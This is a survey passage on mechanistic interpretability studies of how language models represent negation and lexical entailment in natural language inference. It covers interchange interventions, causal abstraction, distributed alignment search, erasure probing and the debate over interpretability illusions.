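Erasing the internal traces of a cue can harm a network's performance because the network may also use them to find the correct answer. Some researchers therefore start from the facts that determine the gold label, such as whether a sentence contains "not", rather than from shortcuts, and ask whether the network represents and uses these facts.

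### Swapping the relation between two nouns

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) asked whether BERT has internal variables that determine the correct label. They built a dataset called MoNLI by taking SNLI sentences and replacing one noun with a more general or more specific one. Of its 2,678 pairs, 1,202 contain a "not" that reverses the direction of entailment. A short algorithm labels every pair correctly. It outputs "entailment" if the premise has the more specific noun and "neutral" otherwise, then switches the label if there is a "not".

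BERT trained on SNLI was right on 94.4% of the pairs without negation but only 2.2% of the pairs with it, so it ignored "not" almost completely. Training on SNLI does little to correct this, since only 38 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference. After further training on some of the negated pairs, BERT scored 90.0% on other negated pairs with different nouns.

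To find out how the retrained BERT did this, Geiger and colleagues used *interchange interventions*. They ran BERT on one pair, the *base*, and replaced its internal state at one location with its state from another pair, the *source*. Here is how this works for two MoNLI pairs:

| | Premise | Hypothesis | Premise noun | "Not" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The three children are not holding plants | The three children are not holding flowers | more general | yes | entailment |
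| Source | A man is talking to someone in a taxi | A man is talking to someone in a car | more specific | no | entailment |
| Base with the source's noun relation | | | more specific | yes | neutral |

Both pairs have the answer "entailment", so if the location holds the finished answer, the swap should change nothing. If it holds the relation between the nouns, the swap should change BERT's answer to "neutral", which cannot be a copy of the source's answer.

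"Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation" focuses on the state at the hypothesis noun in BERT's third layer and reports about 7 million swaps of that state, one for every combination of two examples. In one group of 98 examples, every swap gave the answer that the algorithm predicts, and the same was true in three more groups of 63, 47 and 37 examples. Many swaps in each group changed the answer, which rules out the trivial case where all the examples have the same noun relation and the swaps have no effect.

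The largest group contains less than 4% of the dataset and only 13 of its 69 more specific nouns. However, the search was not exhaustive, and BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) generalized the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A simple algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if changing any of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. For example, suppose a network adds three numbers and one location holds the sum of the first two. Copying that location's state from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 2, 3 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

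They applied this to MQNLI, an artificial dataset in which several quantifiers, negations and adjectives interact. For example, the correct label for "Every baker eats no bread" and "No angry baker eats no bread" is contradiction. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy, and a BiLSTM, an older type of network, reached 46.3%. The researchers then swapped states among 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly. For almost every pair of matching phrases, there was a sizeable group of examples on which the swaps affected BERT's output as if BERT had computed the relation between the phrases. The BiLSTM's groups were much smaller. But the researchers had also trained both networks to predict these relations, so finding them inside BERT is less surprising than it would be after training on whole sentences alone.

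They also trained *probes*, classifiers that predict a variable from the network's internal state. Probes could detect the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location examined, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few, so a network can carry information that does not influence its answer.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes training BERT with interchange interventions so that it represents these relations fully, and hypothesizes that BERT would then solve MQNLI perfectly.

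### Erasing the gold label

Instead of swapping a variable, one can erase it and see whether accuracy falls. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, did this with the natural-logic dataset NLI-XY, where the monotonicity of the sentence frame and the relation between two terms settle the gold label. They used iterative null-space projection, as Joshi and colleagues did for word overlap, and applied it to the final state from which the network computes its answer. For RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI and then HELP, which started at 79.8% accuracy, the results were:

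| Erased variable | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Relation between the terms | +0.06 |
| Monotonicity | −0.09 |
| Both together | +0.32 |
| Gold label | −1.57 |

Rozanova and colleagues conclude that unchanged accuracy after erasing a variable is not evidence that a network ignores it. Taken at face value, the erasure results would imply that RoBERTa needs neither the variables that determine the label nor the label itself. The researchers suspect that the method removes too few directions from a large state that holds the same information several times over. The method also removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and RoBERTa's standard classifier includes a non-linear step.

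Erasing the relation between the terms raised the accuracy of the RoBERTa model trained only on MNLI from 57.2% to 66.2%. This would make sense if the model had been using the relation while ignoring the frame. But if the three kinds of word pair are about equally common, a model that always answered "non-entailment" would also score about two thirds.

They then did the reverse, keeping only the directions that the probes had found. As they added directions, accuracy rose sharply for the gold label and for the relation between the terms. For monotonicity, it rose barely faster than for random directions. Random directions gave erratic results, and as few as three of them sometimes restored the original accuracy. Comparing against a single random set can therefore mislead.

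### Learning which directions to swap

A variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore introduced *distributed alignment search*, which learns which directions to swap. If h_b is the network's state on the base and h_s its state on the source, the new state is

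h_new = h_b + B Bᵀ (h_s − h_b),

where the columns of B are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap replaces the part of the base state that lies along these directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts only B, not the network, so that as many swaps as possible give the answer the algorithm predicts. The share that do so is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA).

On MoNLI, the search reached an IIA of 100% in BERT's ninth layer, using 256 directions for the relation between the nouns and another 256 for negation. Swapping the closest matching neurons instead of these directions gave about 50%. The 100% is the best result from three runs, measured on the same data used to learn the directions.

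A second search made the first result less impressive. Within the directions for the noun relation, Geiger and colleagues found the identities of the premise noun and the hypothesis noun in two separate parts, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. BERT had apparently stored the two nouns there, rather than whether one includes the other. A network that had memorized an answer for each pair of nouns could also pass the first test.

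### Event matching and relative polarity

The studies described so far used networks trained on the task. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues studied two general-purpose language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini Instruct, without training them further. Each prompt contained one or three assumptions and a claim, such as the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA". The model had to answer that the claim must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or cannot be determined (neutral).

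Doan and colleagues propose that models solve this with two variables. *Event matching*, mᵢ, is 1 if assumption i and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise. *Relative polarity*, ρᵢ, records whether both sentences are affirmative or both negated. If the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, then

ρᵢ = pᵢ × p_c and r = Σ mᵢ ρᵢ,

where p_c is the polarity of the claim. The answer is "true" if r is +1, "false" if it is −1 and "cannot be determined" if it is 0. (At most one assumption matches the claim.) In the example, m is 1 and ρ is −1, so the claim is false. If the claim were "John visited PlaceB", m would be 0 and the negation would not matter. If both sentences were negated, ρ would be +1 and the claim would be true.

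This is hard for some models of this size. Only three of the seven models the researchers tried scored above 85% on all their tests, and Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered "true" to almost everything. With three assumptions, Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. Adding or removing a negation in the matching assumption shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant assumption. For Phi-4 Mini, the ratio was 15.

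For each variable, they learned 64 directions at the last token of the claim and another 64 at the token after "Answer:". They tested the directions on new combinations of subject, verb and object, but the individual names, verbs and places had appeared in training.

### Ruling out a copied answer

Directions that simply carry the source's answer could also produce the expected changes. The researchers therefore included swaps in which copying that answer would be wrong. To test event matching, for example, one can use these prompts:

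| | Assumption | Claim | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | John visited PlaceB | John visited PlaceA | cannot be determined |
| Source | Emma did not visit PlaceA | Emma visited PlaceA | false |
| Base with the source's event matching | | | true |

Moving only the match into the base makes the claim true, because both base sentences are affirmative. Copying the source's answer would make it false. There are similar controls for the polarities of the assumption and the claim. The table gives the lowest IIA across each variable's controls, so a high average cannot hide a failure on one of them:

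| Variable | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, after "Answer:" | Phi-4 Mini, after "Answer:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the assumption | 70.2% | 68.3% | 15.3% | 41.7% |
| Polarity of the claim | 88.1% | 77.0% | 13.3% | 52.4% |
| Relative polarity | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Event matching | 90.7% | 88.4% | 62.9% | 68.9% |

The separate polarities are easiest to identify at the end of the claim, while relative polarity stays near 100% up to the answer. One would expect this if the models first read each polarity and then combine them.

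The controls for relative polarity cannot rule out that the intervention only copies the source's answer. When the events match, a relative polarity of +1 always means "true" and −1 always means "false", so the expected answer is always the same as the source's. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish relative polarity from the decision itself in these cases. The 88% to 91% result for event matching is therefore better evidence of an intermediate variable than the 99.9% result for relative polarity.

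The same ambiguity affects a test with other forms of negation. Directions learned from "did not" also worked for "never" and for "failed to", which contains no negation word, with an IIA of at least 98.3%. The models evidently respond to more than the word "not", but directions that encoded the answer would transfer equally well.

### Sources without a matching event

If the directions carried relative polarity itself, they should also work when the source's events do not match. The table shows how often swaps at the end of the claim had the expected effect on a base whose events do match:

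| Source's events | Source's relative polarity | Expected answer | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | same as base | unchanged | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| Match | opposite | reversed | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Do not match | same as base | unchanged | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| Do not match | opposite | reversed | 99.9% | 99.6% |

After "Answer:", the third row drops to 0.1% for Qwen3-8B and 1.6% for Phi-4 Mini. A swap from a source without a match nearly always changes the answer, even when the relative polarity is the same, so we can infer little from the success in the last row. A model may not compute relative polarity when no event matches, since it isn't needed in that case.

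This also weakens an experiment meant to show that the two variables work together. The researchers started from a base without a match and swapped in event matching from one source and relative polarity from another. The models gave the intended answer in 63% to 98% of cases, compared with at most 12.5% when only one variable was swapped. But swapping in a match alone should make the model answer according to the base's own relative polarity. This almost never gave the intended answer, which implies that the base's relative polarity was nearly always the opposite of the second source's. The second source also had no match, and swaps from such sources tend to reverse the answer regardless of what they transfer.

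The results on natural text are mixed. The researchers selected 620 MNLI examples in sets of four, which pair an affirmative or negated premise with an affirmative or negated hypothesis and have the labels that the hypothesis predicts. Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2% of the examples correctly and got all four right in 54.8% of the sets. Phi-4 Mini labelled 54.8% of the examples correctly and got all four right in 18.1% of the sets.

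Swaps made after "Answer:" using the directions learned on the artificial sentences reversed the "true" or "false" answer in 83.2% of the cases where they should have for Qwen3-8B, and 65.3% for Phi-4 Mini. Swaps at the end of the claim, where the IIA had been almost 100%, did so in only 25.9% and 36.9%. The directions therefore transfer much better after "Answer:", where they are hardest to tell apart from the answer.

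The hypothesis does not cover some simple negations. For example, "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but the equation gives "cannot be determined" because the subjects differ.

### Can a swap create the pathway it finds?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap along learned directions can change the answer through a pathway the network does not normally use. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the middle unit plus the last one. The first unit never affects the output and the middle unit is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the last unit.

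Swapping along the direction that combines the first two units equally, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap uses the difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the middle unit, which is normally inactive. The result therefore only appears to show where the network stores its input.

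They report a similar case in GPT-2, which has to complete a sentence where Mary and John visit a store and John hands a bottle of milk to somebody, the correct answer being "Mary". Changing one internal layer's state along a learned direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. This fell to 13.5% without the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, and replacing the layer's entire state did not reduce the preference at all. A direction in the main stream of information between layers passed the same check, since its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

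Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check also rejects correct explanations. In the tiny network, the last unit does carry the input, but removing the part of its direction that cannot affect the output makes the same swap give 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the chosen name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In a factual recall experiment they also criticize, the search learned a direction from a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the source's answer, so they recommend learning from many examples and testing on others.

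The reply is convincing about the check, but a search may still find control where a network has no matching variable. Geiger and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on untrained networks that performed at chance. The IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because the search had more random structure to exploit.

Doan and colleagues meet several of these concerns. They tested on new events and swapped directions in the hidden state of a whole layer, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely. They also replaced each variable's part of the state with values from random examples. For relative polarity, this lowered accuracy by 50 to 64 points more than doing the same to random directions. However, this does not show that the model normally uses the pathway, because inserting random values along the misleading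 direction in the tiny network would also change the output.

### Correct processing and shortcuts side by side

A model can contain both a shortcut and a variable that determines the correct label. Zhou and colleagues found a shortcut in late attention layers on prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and they also traced how the same models process negation correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, early layers copy information about "not" to the position of the word it negates. Around layer 14, attention moves a representation of the negated phrase to the end of the prompt. The representation of "not gas", for example, favours "solid". Blocking attention around layer 14 made the model much worse on negated prompts, while blocking it around layer 17 improved the model's performance.

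The shortcut seems to form early. During the training of another model, OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply, then recovered and levelled off. The model's preferences responded to negation from an early stage.

Zhou and colleagues found signs of the model constructing the opposite concept in more than 80% of examples and suppressing the negated one in more than 30%. They used the same lenient criterion for both, requiring only one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, describe a somewhat different mechanism. When asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model suppresses "Madrid" and promotes a favoured alternative such as "Paris". The models they tested still repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases.

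A network may also use a cue to compute the right variable. In Doan and colleagues' artificial sentences, two events match if and only if their subject, verb and object are the same words. A model could detect this by checking for repeated words, the same cue that misleads BERT on HANS. Unlike some HANS pairs, these sentences never swap subject and object, so they can't show whether a model understands an event or only recognizes its words.

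Finally, IIA records only whether the answer changes, so it can miss a shortcut that is too weak to decide the answer in the test sentences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's preference for "false" over "true" is

1.5n − 4ρ,

where n is 1 if the claim contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The first term is a shortcut from negation to contradiction. Because 4 is larger than 1.5, reversing ρ always reverses the answer, and the IIA is 100%. Now suppose that matching events is harder in ordinary text and the weight of ρ falls from 4 to 1. For a true claim with "not", the preference is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the model wrongly answers "false".

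Comparing the strength of the preference as well as the answer would reveal the shortcut in the artificial sentences. The preference is −4 when both sentences are affirmative and −2.5 when both are negated. The gold label is "true" in both cases, so the difference of 1.5 is a controlled direct effect of the negation.
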